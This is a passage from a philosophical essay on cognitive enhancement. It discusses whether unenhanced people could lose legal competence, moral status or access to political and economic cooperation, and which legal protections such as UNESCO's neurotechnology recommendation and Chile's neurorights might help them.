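The test that compares her with the average is hard to justify, because it would take away her rights even when her life was going as well as before. A commenter on Econlib (2012), who had taught economics, compared intelligence with income, arguing that if the poorest person is a millionaire, nobody should care how much richer Bill Gates is, and that people likewise need only be smart enough to make good decisions. The comparison is good, but it has a weakness that supports Wikler's argument. Just as a million dollars buys less if richer people bid up the price of every house, making good decisions takes more intelligence if cleverer people write all the contracts.

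Wikler's early argument depends on whether people can manage ordinary tasks, so it protects normal adults only as long as they can. His 2009 conclusion follows from the same test once those tasks become too hard for them.

Cofnas argues that many adults already fail this test. He cites an American literacy survey from the early 1990s that tested people on everyday tasks. About 77 per cent of adults scored below the level needed to reliably work out a waiting time from a moderately complicated bus timetable. About 16 per cent could not reliably do anything harder than find the expiry date on a driving licence. In another study, of 2,659 outpatients at two public hospitals, 41.6 per cent did not understand directions for taking medicine on an empty stomach.

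Cofnas attributes such failures largely to low general intelligence. Schooling and language must also matter, since many of the survey's lowest scorers had left school early or were immigrants still learning English. Whatever the cause, if competence meant managing all of society's ordinary tasks, 77 per cent of Americans would be incompetent. Yet nobody proposes to appoint guardians for them, and those who cannot read a timetable can get help by asking the driver.

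A competence test can also become stricter while the tasks stay the same. Bielby (2006) distinguishes risk-relative competence from competence at a task or in society. A risk-relative test requires more ability for a decision if a mistake could do more harm. Hospitals do something similar when they question a patient who refuses life-saving surgery more closely than one who refuses a painkiller. Enhanced doctors would foresee dangers that nobody sees now. If they based the standard on those dangers, they might require high ability for choices that people now consider routine.

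A permanent threshold avoids this drift, but somebody has to justify the number. People in a farming village would presumably have chosen a lower one, and it is unclear why the demands of our own period should set the standard forever. A permanent threshold also would not save Ines any money, because settling who has the right to make a decision does not guarantee that the person can cope with the consequences. A society that adopted one would need other ways to prevent that harm.

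### Gentzel's reply

Michael Gentzel, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Camden, answered Wikler in *Protecting civil liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023). Gentzel relies on classical liberalism, which gives individual liberty priority over most other aims of government. He accepts that it lets competent people restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good. But he argues that it does not let cognitively enhanced people do the same to cognitively normal people, because normal adults are already competent and other people's enhancement does not change that.

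Liberal theory offers at least two reasons to treat the cases differently. One comes from the distinction between soft and hard paternalism. Soft paternalists would stop people from harming themselves only when the choice is not really voluntary, for example because they are confused or misinformed. Hard paternalists would sometimes stop a fully voluntary choice too. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that Feinberg opposed only the hard kind. A normal adult's choice does not become less voluntary because someone cleverer would have chosen differently. On this view, an enhanced official could stop a sale to Ines until she understood what the contract would cost her, but could not then forbid her to sign it.

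The other reason is that no one could rely on a liberty that lasted only until somebody abler came along. On a ladder of minds like Helm-Burger's, everyone below the top, including most of the enhanced, would be a ward of the people above. A moderately enhanced person therefore has a selfish reason to support a permanent threshold. A group that controlled all further enhancement would not, because it could stop anyone from overtaking it.

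Gentzel's reply works against anyone who thinks that greater intelligence is enough to justify paternalism. Wikler can answer that he never relied on that claim, since in his argument normal adults really do become incompetent. Gentzel therefore also has to reject the test of ordinary tasks, at least when the enhanced have made the tasks harder. There is good reason to reject it then, because if a majority could make people incompetent by changing the rules and then use their incompetence to take away their rights, those rights would not protect them from the majority.

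### Hanson's challenge

In the Overcoming Bias post, the economist Robin Hanson used Wikler's conclusion to challenge people who support paternalism today. He asked whether those who believe their superior minds justify ruling other people's lives would accept rule by future people with greatly enhanced minds. Anyone who says no has to name a difference between the two cases other than which side they are on.

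One reader of Overcoming Bias replied that hypocrisy is not evidence that an argument is wrong. That is true, and a consistent paternalist could answer yes to Hanson's question. Another reader said they would welcome a friendly AI as a ruler because it would keep them alive, happy and more intelligent by their own standards. But the question is still useful to paternalists who hesitate. They would probably want proof that the enhanced understood their aims, restrictions no wider than the danger, and a way to appeal, and they could hardly deny the same conditions to the people whose choices they restrict now.

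The philosopher Sarah Conly may have the best answer to Hanson, although enhancement would weaken it. She defends coercive laws, such as a ban on cigarettes. As Cofnas describes her argument, everyone has much the same biases, so these laws do not put a superior class in charge of an inferior one. Legislators would be banning cigarettes for themselves as well, at a moment when they were not tempted. If enhancement removed those biases, enhanced legislators would be restricting other people for weaknesses they themselves no longer had. Cofnas thinks ordinary differences in intelligence already have this effect, but he accepts paternalism anyway. He supports the bans Conly wants and thinks targeted intervention, which might be coercive, could be appropriate for patients who cannot follow their treatment.

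Another of Hanson's readers doubted that the enhanced would know other people's interests well enough to rule them. Greater intelligence does not automatically reveal what someone else wants from life. This reader also suggested that rationality has an upper limit, so each generation of enhancements would mainly add speed, which alone would not justify paternalism. But a difference in speed could be enough to ruin someone. If terms change every hour and Ines needs a week to read them, she will lose money even if her reasoning is perfect.

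### From guardianship to support

Disability law is the closest thing to a test of these ideas. Under full guardianship, a court can take away an adult's power to choose a home, spend money, sign contracts and consent to medical treatment, and give it to somebody else. Courts traditionally treated competence as all or nothing. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people*, whose title uses what was then the standard term, questions that tradition and argues that laws on limited guardianship, which remove only particular powers, can give people more freedom without sacrificing the protection they need. Under such a law, a court could appoint someone to approve Ines's investments and leave her in charge of everything else.

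International law has since moved further. Under Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, so the law must recognise their contracts and other legal decisions. Governments must also give them access to the support they need to make such decisions, with safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention concluded that governments must replace guardianship with supported decision-making, and that poor mental capacity can never justify denying someone legal capacity. Not every government agrees, and when Canada ratified the convention, it reserved the right to let others decide for someone in some circumstances.

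In supported decision-making, a disabled adult chooses people to explain the options and help communicate the decision, but the adult makes the decision. In 2015 Texas became the first American state to recognise such agreements in law, and in 2018 Peru largely abolished guardianship for disabled adults. This approach rejects step 1 of Wikler's argument, because it treats difficulty in managing one's affairs as a reason to receive help rather than to lose rights.

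The research on supported decision-making is encouraging but thin. In 2013 the legal scholars Nina Kohn, Jeremy Blumenthal and Amy Campbell found little evidence on how well it worked or how far supporters steered the decisions. Evaluators of a later pilot in Massachusetts found no sign of abuse or exploitation and reported that participants became more confident. But the pilot followed only nine people, too few to show that abuse is rare. If one arrangement in four led to abuse, a group of nine would still have no cases about 8 per cent of the time (0.75⁹ ≈ 0.08). These participants also had supporters they trusted, which may have made abuse less likely.

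The harder cases involve people who cannot express a clear wish, or whose wishes would lead to disaster. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, argue that others can respect the decisions of people with marginal autonomy, whose ability to decide for themselves is limited, while still recognizing the need to protect them from harm. For someone about to sign away a home during a delusion, that seems more realistic than the UN committee's position. Most unenhanced adults would be far more capable than this. They could say what they wanted and why, and would mainly need someone to explain a complicated world to them.

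An enhanced supporter might easily steer an unenhanced person, though. When a supporter manipulates a disabled person, relatives can often tell, because they understand the choice as well as the supporter does. An unenhanced family might not notice manipulation by someone far more intelligent. Supporters with a smaller advantage in intelligence would be safer, as would an AI adviser that the unenhanced person had chosen.

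### Help before guardianship

If enhanced people made daily life harder and gained from the change, they would owe something to those who lost by it. A town that replaced a ramp with steps should put the ramp back or build a lift, not appoint someone to carry wheelchair users wherever that person thinks they ought to go. This argument holds even if Wikler is right about step 4. The majority may be free to change society, as long as it prevents or repairs the damage before using it as a reason to take away anyone's rights.

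A simpler environment is often cheap to provide. Cofnas cites a study in which patients at public clinics read, on average, at about the level of an 11-year-old, while most of the leaflets were written at the level of the last years of school or the first years of college. Rewriting a hospital's leaflets costs far less than having a court appoint guardians for its patients. Similarly, a simple pension fund could exist alongside the complicated ones. Enhanced savers would not have to use it, which would answer a reader of Overcoming Bias who complained that society already holds capable people back, with warning labels on cups of hot coffee and lessons at the pace of the slowest pupil.

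Some shared systems can operate to only one standard. Enhanced drivers might be able to travel safely at 250 kilometres an hour, but not on a road shared with people whose reactions were much slower. The government would have to slow everyone down, build separate roads or keep unenhanced drivers off the fast ones. Keeping them off would be easier to justify than guardianship, because it would also protect other people, but the government would still owe them another way to travel.

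Another reader, who posted as Sideways, objected to simplification, arguing that disabled adults vote, marry and have careers in a complicated society if they get the support they need, and do not want it to "regress to accommodate them". Support would give unenhanced people access to more of what an enhanced society offers, but they would depend on a supporter, whereas they could read a simple contract alone. They would therefore have reason to want both support and simplicity, and to choose between them case by case.

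They might also refuse both. Disability advocates speak of the "dignity of risk", the idea that a life without the chance to make mistakes is not fully one's own. If Ines understood that a complicated fund would probably leave her with less than half of what she could otherwise have had, and still wanted it, a soft paternalist would let her buy it. A hard paternalist might at least limit how much she could invest, so that she could make a mistake without losing everything.

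Enhanced people might reply that the best help they could offer is enhancement. As with voting, this would be a genuine offer only if people could decline it without losing their rights. Guardianship could remove the need for their consent. A guardian can often consent to medical treatment for the person in their care, so once a court declared Ines incompetent, an enhanced guardian who sincerely wanted to restore her independence could agree to a brain implant that she had refused for years.

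## Would the unenhanced lose moral status or be shut out of cooperation?

A guardian who consents to an implant that Ines has refused is at least trying to help her, but the enhanced might also harm unenhanced people for somebody else's benefit and have a moral argument for doing so. If enhancement raised people's moral status, the enhanced might be entitled to use ordinary humans much as humans now use laboratory monkeys. Even if everyone's status stayed equal, the enhanced might build a political and economic system too demanding for others to join. The philosopher Allen Buchanan discussed both possibilities in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He doubted that enhancement could raise anyone's status above that of a person, but he took the risk of exclusion seriously.

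### Buchanan's threshold

Anything that counts morally in its own right has moral standing. A sheep has it, because someone who is cruel to a sheep wrongs the animal itself. Beings with standing can differ in moral status, and most people think a person's status is higher than a sheep's. Agar's *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2012) distinguishes raising people's status, which would change how others had to treat them, from moral enhancement, which would change how they behaved.

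For Buchanan, a person is a being that can reason about what to do, answer for its actions and hold others to account. He treats personhood as a threshold, so a being that has these abilities does not gain higher status by reasoning better. That would explain why a brilliant judge and a slow-witted neighbour have the same right not to be killed. Improving a person's abilities would therefore produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being", and the unenhanced, still above the threshold, would keep all their rights as persons. Buchanan admits that a higher threshold might exist even if no one can imagine it, but he finds the idea unconvincing until somebody describes one.

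A person's moral status does not protect them absolutely. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) points out that most people would accept killing one innocent person if that were the only way to save a very large number, which he sets at about a thousand for the sake of argument. He then imagines "supra-persons", who live longer than we do, have a greater capacity for well-being, and exceed us in mental ability by more than we exceed the cleverest animals. He thinks it might be permissible to kill one ordinary person to save 900 supra-persons, while killing one supra-person might be permissible only if it saved 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000. Anyone who shares these intuitions already believes in a status above personhood, though only for beings far beyond anything embryo selection could produce.

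### Could there be a higher status?

Agar answers Buchanan by distinguishing strong thresholds for moral status, above which no improvement in ability changes status, from weak ones, above which moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. A language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes uses weak thresholds. Two intermediate students can differ considerably in ability and still belong in the same class, until one improves enough to move up. If all human persons belong to one such class, their equal status is no evidence about the status of beings far outside the human range.

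Agar does not expect ordinary people to be able to describe the next class of moral status. If it requires a form of reasoning they cannot do, they cannot fully understand the requirement, just as someone who could never reproduce the main steps of a proof does not really understand the proof. He would therefore defer to enhanced beings who sincerely reported that they had a higher status, as he defers to better mathematicians who tell him that 0.999 recurring equals 1. But the enhanced, unlike the mathematicians, would gain a great deal from being believed, and ordinary people would have trouble checking whether they were sincere.

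Agar's positive evidence is an induction from three levels of moral status. Rocks have none, sentient animals such as sheep have some, and persons have more. He sees no upper limit to practical reasoning, just as he sees none to mathematics. Since the small range of minds we know already contains differences in status, he thinks the vast range above us probably contains more. He compares this with the search for intelligent life on other planets, which extrapolates from one inhabited planet, whereas he has three observations.

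Three cases are still very few, and they suggest a different pattern from the one Agar needs. Sheep differ from rocks because they can feel, and persons differ from sheep because they can reason and answer for what they do. Each rise in status came with a new kind of capacity rather than more of an old one. McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about this, but replies that enhancing many abilities together could produce a new capacity, as seems to have happened when self-consciousness evolved. A supra-person might, for example, directly experience other people's mental states while reflecting on them from a separate point of view. That would probably make someone a better moral agent, but it is less clear why it would make sacrificing that person harder to justify than sacrificing anyone else.

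The philosopher David DeGrazia thinks that a difference in degree could be enough for a difference in moral status. He imagines post-persons, his term for beings with abilities far above a person's. They judge impartially, make sound moral decisions under stress and hardly ever give in to temptation, and they regard ordinary people as haphazard moral agents. Buchanan can reply that haphazard agents are still accountable, which is all his threshold requires. DeGrazia answers that a trained dog is slightly accountable too, since its owner can expect it to come when called, but nobody concludes that the dog has a person's status. He argues that if humans may treat a very large shortfall in accountability as a difference in kind, post-persons may do the same.

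Comparing unenhanced people to dogs is not quite fair, because a dog can learn a rule but, unlike an unenhanced person, cannot ask for the reason behind it or object that it is unjust. An unenhanced person can do this even when arguing with someone far cleverer.

DeGrazia would rather give up levels of moral status. On his Interests Model, which Douglas (2012) discusses in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, all sentient beings have the same status, but we owe more to those with more or stronger interests. A rescuer should normally save a human before a dog because the human has more to lose, not because the human has higher status. This would spare the unenhanced a lower status, but it might not help them in an emergency. In a lifeboat, an enhanced passenger who could expect to live for a thousand years would have more to lose than anyone else.

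### What a sliding scale would mean today

The simplest way to give the enhanced a higher moral status would be to let status rise in proportion to ability. McMahan considers this view but says he knows of nobody who holds it. It would also give people unequal status today, because they already differ in ability. The table compares it with three other views, using an invented scale on which today's average ability is 100. Each figure is the number of ordinary lives that would have to be at stake for it to be permissible to kill the person described, based on McMahan's figure of a thousand for an average adult.

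| View of moral status | Ability 20 | Ability 70 | Ability 100 | Ability 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to ability | 200 | 700 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| One threshold, at 50 | Fewer than 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two thresholds, at 50 and 300 | Fewer than 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Equal for every human being | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

On a sliding scale, a person with an ability of 70 would have a weaker right to life today than an average neighbour. A single threshold removes that difference but leaves out anyone who falls below it. McMahan's essay is mainly about such people, who are conscious but have mental capacities and potential no higher than those of the most developed animals. Most people would accept killing a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life, but nobody proposes killing a disabled person with similar capacities for the same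 purpose. McMahan thinks no philosopher has shown how to reconcile these views. Treating all humans equally protects everyone in the table, but its defenders have to explain why being human matters so much when many people do not give human embryos the same protection.

Anyone who says that the enhanced would matter more because they think better must explain why severely disabled people do not matter less. McMahan thinks that people who find a higher status for supra-persons plausible have strong reason to believe that status depends on psychological capacity. By the same reasoning, people who are certain that disabled humans have full status have a reason to doubt that enhancement could create a higher one. McMahan is suspicious of a single line with all humans above it and all animals below, calling it "too congenial to be true". But the inconsistency he finds is also a reason to treat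 animals better, and he urges campaigners for disabled people's rights to become vegetarians.

These comparisons can do harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that theorists have often used disability to test intuitions about who falls within the scope of justice, and have only recently begun to take disabled scholars' perspectives seriously. McMahan accepts that merely raising the question could lead to worse treatment of people who have often suffered neglect and cruelty.

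Philosophers disagree about whether greater ability would raise moral status. Gray (2020) argues in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* that status should depend on vulnerability. On this view, radically enhanced people who could adjust their own moods and pain would be less vulnerable, so they would have lower status than everyone else. That would protect the unenhanced, but by similar reasoning someone born unable to feel pain might count for less than other people.

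### Harm without wrongdoing

If a higher moral status is possible, Agar thinks it would be wrong to create beings who had it, even if they always treated everyone else as morality required. He worries that morality would then permit sacrificing ordinary people for the benefit of these post-persons. At present, people may sacrifice a person only to prevent a catastrophe, not to gain a benefit, so medical researchers may not run lethal experiments on unwilling patients, however useful the results. But researchers do run such experiments on monkeys, and Agar infers that persons are protected because they have the highest status of anyone involved. If post-persons existed, ordinary people would no longer have the highest status, and as close biological relatives they might be ideal subjects for research into post-persons' diseases.

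Agar also does not expect the subjects to share in the benefits. Monkeys have contributed to research on Parkinson's disease, but people would strongly object if a doctor put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, he concludes that people should avoid the risk by limiting cognitive enhancement.

The philosopher Thomas Douglas disagrees with both Buchanan and Agar. In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013), he argues that Buchanan does not remove the worry that enhancement could harm ordinary people by creating beings of higher status. His own answer is that such enhancement could make ordinary people less immune to permissible harm without making the overall distribution of immunity worse. Suppose that each person in a group of 100 may be sacrificed only to save at least 1,000 lives. If 60 are enhanced and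 their threshold rises to 2,000, while the threshold for the other 40 falls to 900, the average rises to 1,560 even though the 40 are less protected than before.

In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), a reply to Agar, Douglas points out that humans often mistreat animals, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat humans. He argues that the fair comparison is with a world in which humans used animals only when morality allowed it and gave them whatever compensation morality required. Animals might be no worse off in that world than if humans had never existed.

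Douglas adds that the harm might be justified even without compensation. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add humans to a world of animals. Adding them would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the humans would have rich and fulfilling lives, so it is far from clear that the observer should refuse. Post-persons' lives might be richer still. People who were enhanced would also benefit, provided they remained the same individuals, because sacrificing them would become harder to justify.

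This is a reasonable answer to whether a world with post-persons would be better, but it would be much less useful to a government that had to justify itself to the people it ruled. Unenhanced citizens could reasonably reject a law that made them easier to sacrifice, even if they agreed that the enhanced had wonderful lives.

### Bridge and Go Fish

Exclusion does not depend on any of this. Buchanan observes that people's abilities determine which forms of cooperation are possible among them, and in Gray's account he illustrates this with card games. Bridge players may leave out people who can play only Go Fish, a simple children's game, without thinking that those people matter less. They have a real interest in playing a more complicated game, and they need partners who can follow it. Similarly, the enhanced might want institutions that ordinary people could not join, with a richer set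 of rights for participants and a simpler set for everyone else. Sparrow extends the argument to people whose character, not intellect, has improved.

Buchanan had worked on a similar problem with Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler in *From Chance to Choice* (2000). As Arneson explains in *Is Moral Theory Perplexed by New Genetic Technology?*, the book concerns the "dominant scheme of social cooperation", meaning whatever it takes to participate fully in a society's economy, government and schools. As in Wikler's argument about paternalism, a society's choice of scheme partly determines who will count as disabled. Less able people have an interest in a scheme they can join, while more able people have an interest in one that lets them do more. Arneson complains that the book does not weigh these interests against each other.

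He favours the priority view, on which a gain in well-being matters more the worse off the person who receives it. The view can't be applied until someone decides how much more. Suppose the moral value of a life is the square root of its well-being, and a new scheme would raise each enhanced person from 100 to 117 and lower each unenhanced person from 64 to 49. Each enhanced life then gains about 0.82 in value (from 10 to 10.82), and each unenhanced life loses 1 (from 8 to 7). If the groups are equal in size, the society should keep the old scheme, although the new one would produce more total well-being. But once there are more than about 12 enhanced people for every 10 unenhanced, the new scheme has the greater moral value. A steeper weighting would raise that ratio, but the unenhanced would still lose protection as their share of the population fell.

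Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, notes that most people think ordinary adults may set up political institutions too complex for children and some cognitively disabled adults to take part in. By analogy, he suggests, beings capable of much more sophisticated coordination might have the right to replace ordinary people's institutions with their own. He calls this a kind of metaharm, because enhancement would make it permissible to harm the unenhanced in more circumstances, in this case by excluding them. He does not think this alone is a decisive reason against allowing enhancement, which might also bring the unenhanced lower prices, faster scientific progress and better protection from pandemics.

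The parallel with children and severely disabled adults is weaker than it looks, because children's exclusion is temporary and disability law increasingly favours support over exclusion. Nor was either group once a full partner in a simpler democracy that everyone else then dismantled, whereas the enhanced would be taking over institutions that ordinary people had built and were still using.

### A legislature that moves too fast

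Imagine a parliament with 55 enhanced members and 45 unenhanced ones. It used to revise a bill about once a week, but the enhanced members can study a new draft in minutes, so they vote to change the procedure. Now, on the day of a final vote, the clerk issues a revised draft every ten minutes from nine until five, 48 in all.

An unenhanced member needs five hours to work through a draft, even with an AI adviser. She starts the first one at nine and finishes at two, just as draft 31 appears. If she starts on that, she will finish at seven, two hours after the vote. At 3.40, in draft 41, a colleague removes the funding for clinics that treat unenhanced patients, and she finds out the next day.

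Nobody has lost a vote. Her constituents elected her in the usual way, and the 45 unenhanced members can still vote against any bill they have not had time to read, and will defeat it whenever six enhanced members join them. But legislators do much more than refuse bills. The unenhanced members can no longer suggest better wording, trade their support on one clause for a concession on another, or warn the public in time. If they blocked every bill they had not read, the enhanced would soon have a plausible case for taking away their votes as well.

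A new language could shut out unenhanced members, as well as voters, even if they had plenty of time. If enhanced members wrote laws in a notation that combined thousands of conditions in a single expression, an unenhanced member might study a bill for a year and still not understand it. A short summary in plain English would have to leave out most of the conditions, so she would depend on whoever decided which ones mattered.

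The enhanced members may have good reasons for the change. If each of the 48 drafts had to wait five hours for her, the bill would take 240 hours, or 30 eight-hour days. In an epidemic, that delay might cause more deaths than the clinics would prevent. Their interest in cooperating faster is as real as the bridge players' interest in bridge, and much more important.

But people who cannot play bridge can choose another game, while people who cannot follow their parliament still have to obey its laws and pay its taxes. The enhanced therefore have a strong claim to run their own companies and research institutes as fast as they like, but a much weaker claim to run the only legislature at that pace.

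### Why equal status is not enough

Losing moral status would harm a person more than being excluded from cooperation, because it could lead to their death. But exclusion is the more important problem for people designing institutions. One reason is that only radical enhancement would raise a serious question about status, and *Weak transhumanism* notes that even some radical changes, such as the ability to run at 100 miles an hour, would not. Legislators can also guard against a loss of status without settling the philosophical question, by giving everyone the same legal protection against being killed or used in experiments. Breaches of such a law would usually be easy to recognise.

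Exclusion could begin with a much smaller gap in ability. If some members of a parliament read five times as fast as their colleagues, the others could find its work hard to follow. Each change of procedure might be sensible on its own, as with each decision handed to AI.

Equal moral status does not prevent exclusion from cooperation, because it mainly limits what others may do to a person. It does not settle which activities others must arrange so that the person can take part. A deaf citizen at a public meeting without an interpreter has the same moral status as everyone else there but cannot follow the debate. Buchanan can therefore consistently believe that the unenhanced would keep all their rights as persons and fear that they would be shut out of the main forms of cooperation.

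Defenders of the unenhanced could reply that an effective say in government is one of the rights of persons. That is probably the best reply, but it leaves open how much speed and complexity a parliament should give up. If every draft had to be simple enough for the least able citizen, the parliament might be unable to regulate advanced AI at all. If drafts only had to be simple enough for the average member, more people would be excluded each time the average rose. The rising average could also make people incompetent by Wikler's test, so they might lose control of their private affairs as well as their political influence.

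Exclusion could also weaken the protection that equal status gives. Douglas suggests that people with very different capacities may become unable to empathise with the unenhanced. Enhanced legislators who never had to bargain with unenhanced colleagues would also have little practice at empathising with them. If those legislators later debated whether to allow medical experiments on unenhanced people, the potential subjects might not be able to follow the debate.

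## What protections would the unenhanced need, and who would enforce them?

Unenhanced people would need more than a ban on medical experiments to stay employed, solvent and able to deal with a bank or a court. The enhanced would have to pay for much of the added protection. Five protections would cover most of these needs, but no country has enacted all five.

| Protection | What it would forbid | What it would require |
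|---|---|---|
| Right to refuse enhancement | Forced treatment, and jobs, benefits or votes that depend on accepting it | The person's own consent, even if a guardian manages their money |
| Right of access to enhancement | Turning people away because of their group, region or politics | Public money for those who cannot pay |
| Protection from discrimination | Using enhancement status to hire, insure, house or admit people | Proof that any test of ability matches the job |
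| Guaranteed income or share of wealth | Leaving people destitute when nobody will buy their work | Regular payments, or shares in whatever earns the money |
| Services usable without enhancement | Ballots, courts, clinics and banks that work only through an implant | A version that an ordinary adult can use |

The right to refuse would stop a guardian who managed Ines's savings from also consenting to an implant for her. Indirect pressure is harder to stop. If every hospital within reach hires only nurses with memory implants, a nurse who uses her right to decline one will have to give up nursing.

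Giving every family access to embryo selection would be expensive, even for today's modest gains. Testing ten embryos at Orchid Health's price, plus one IVF cycle, costs about $40,000. In a country with a million births a year, that would come to $40 billion a year, for a gain of about 6 IQ points per child. A right to treatment before birth would also have to cover treatments for adults, or someone whose parents used the best service of 2026 would have no way to catch up with people born using a much better one in 2036.

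A 2008 US law already forbids some discrimination of this kind by barring employers and health insurers from using people's genetic information against them. It does not bind life insurers, and it would not cover implants, which are not genetic information. Employers could also favor enhanced applicants without asking about enhancement. If enhancement adds 60 IQ points, a hard enough entrance test will exclude nearly everyone without it. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled that employers could not use tests that excluded far more Black than white applicants unless the tests measured ability to do the job. A similar rule would stop a bus company from rejecting unenhanced drivers for weak abstract reasoning, but a hospital could still prefer enhanced surgeons if fewer of their patients died.

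A guaranteed income can prevent poverty and still leave people with a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose payments to the unenhanced start at 20 per cent of national income and rise only with prices, while the economy grows by 8 per cent a year after inflation. After 20 years they make up

20 ÷ 1.08²⁰ ≈ 4.3 per cent of national income.

The payments buy as much bread as before, but they may no longer cover a house or a good lawyer, because richer buyers have bid up the price of both. A fixed share of the country's wealth would grow with the economy.

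Services that work without enhancement become harder to defend as fewer people use them. If staffed counters, paper forms and plain-language hearings cost a fixed $1 billion a year, that is $20 per user for 50 million users and $2,000 per user for 500,000. A finance minister would be most tempted to cut these services when the people who needed them had too few votes to prevent it.

### The law in 2026

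The broadest international text is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025. It covers devices and procedures that interact with the nervous system. It calls on governments to ensure that enhancement laws do not worsen social inequality. Workers should be free to opt in or out of neurotechnology, and firms should decide with them how to use it. Healthy children should not receive it to improve their performance. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, governments should also prohibit direct or indirect pressure to accept enhancement, which would cover the nurse.

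UN News (2025) describes UNESCO's Recommendation on neurotechnology as non-binding guidance, so a government that ignores it breaks no law. Inside Privacy notes that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI helped inspire the European Union's AI Act, so this one may also influence later legislation. However, it does not cover embryo selection or gene editing, which are not neurotechnology, and its main provisions do not include an income for people who decline enhancement.

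Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to include a rule that courts can enforce: science and technology must serve people and respect their physical and psychological integrity, and the law must especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026) lists the five "neurorights" in the more ambitious original proposal: mental privacy, personal identity and autonomy, free will, equal access to cognitive augmentation, and protection from biased algorithms. Legislators had trouble defining words such as "mind", and none of the five became a separate right.

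The leading case is about data from a headset that records brain activity. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had co-sponsored the amendment, bought the headset from the American company Emotiv. He chose the free licence, which did not let him export his recordings, and Emotiv kept them on its servers. In 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete them and told the public health agency to examine the product. The agency concluded in 2024 that the headset was not a medical device, because Emotiv did not sell it for diagnosis or treatment. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* points out that no regulator is clearly responsible for the scores and profiles that such products infer from brain signals.

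Belisario and colleagues think the amendment adds little to existing rights to privacy and integrity, and that the court could have ordered the deletion under ordinary data-protection law. They also fear that a bill implementing the amendment would stop doctors from using brain-computer interfaces with patients who cannot consent, including some who have no other way to communicate. They thought the bill was unlikely to be revived, but a committee of the lower house was hearing experts on it in April 2026. In July, CNN Chile's *¿Fin a la adicción a las redes sociales?* (2026) reported that the same committee had backed three bills on children's safety online, based partly on the constitutional protection of brain activity.

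These measures would give unenhanced Chileans limited help. The amendment mainly protects people from devices that read or alter their brains, and someone who never uses one could still lose a job to someone who does. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want* (Inglese and Lavazza, 2021) quotes the bill's aim of fair access to enhancing neurotechnology "without arbitrary discriminations". But *On pharmacological neuroenhancement as part of the new neurorights' pioneering legislation* (Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini, 2023) found no specific article creating a right to such access, and no statement of whether the bill covered drugs.

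Chile's amendment might also fail to protect the unenhanced from other people's devices. Inglese and Lavazza warn that enhanced people could violate the mental privacy of everyone they meet by using tools that detect emotions or thoughts. If an enhanced buyer used an implant to infer from a seller's eyes and pulse how desperate she was, the amendment might not apply, because the information would not have come from her brain activity. UNESCO's text would apply, because it covers eye tracking and heart rate when they are used to infer a mental state.

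Some scholars propose a right to cognitive liberty. *On Neurorights* (Ienca, 2021) traces the idea to the early 2000s, when Wrye Sententia defined it as the right "to control one's own consciousness and electrochemical thought process". *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) placed it beside rights to mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Cognitive liberty protects both people who want an implant and people who don't, but it does not oblige anyone to pay for the implant or to keep life manageable without one. If most people accept enhancement, refusing it becomes harder, even though nobody has violated anyone's cognitive liberty.

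### What a liberal state owes people who refuse

The enhanced may ask why they should pay for people who refused enhancement. Bognar considers this question in a scenario where nearly everyone in a liberal state could have safe enhancement, but many citizens refuse it. He attributes their refusal to distrust and to beliefs that nature is kind and technology dangerous, or that people who alter their genes stop being fully human. Over time the enhanced become healthier, more intelligent and richer, and cooperate more with one another. The unenhanced keep all their legal rights but gradually lose the good jobs and become an underclass.

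Bognar thinks it is hard to condemn this outcome using John Rawls's theory of justice. Everyone has the same basic liberties. Rawls allows economic inequality if it benefits the worst off, and more productive people might raise everybody's income. He also requires fair equality of opportunity, so that people with equal talent who make equal effort have the same chances whatever their background. Here talents have become unequal, largely through choice, and the state cannot close the gap by offering a treatment that people have already turned down.

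Luck egalitarians hold that society should compensate people for bad luck but not for the results of their own choices. Refusing enhancement looks like a choice, although growing up among people who distrust doctors looks like luck. Bognar considers a test from the philosopher Shlomi Segall, under which a disadvantage counts as bad luck if it would be unreasonable for society to expect the person to avoid it. He suggests that people on both sides could agree that society cannot reasonably expect anyone to use enhancement, because that is a private decision. He concludes that the disadvantage, even if unfortunate, results from choice and is not unjust, so the state owes the unenhanced nothing.

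That last step seems to support the opposite conclusion. People can avoid the disadvantage only by accepting enhancement, so if society cannot reasonably expect them to accept it, it cannot reasonably expect them to avoid the disadvantage. By Segall's test, they are then victims of bad luck and the state owes them compensation. Laws on religion often work like this. Many countries require employers to make some allowance for a worker who will not work on the Sabbath, although the worker could choose to. Bognar could drop the test and rely on the ordinary meaning of "choice", but he would then need another answer to the point about upbringing.

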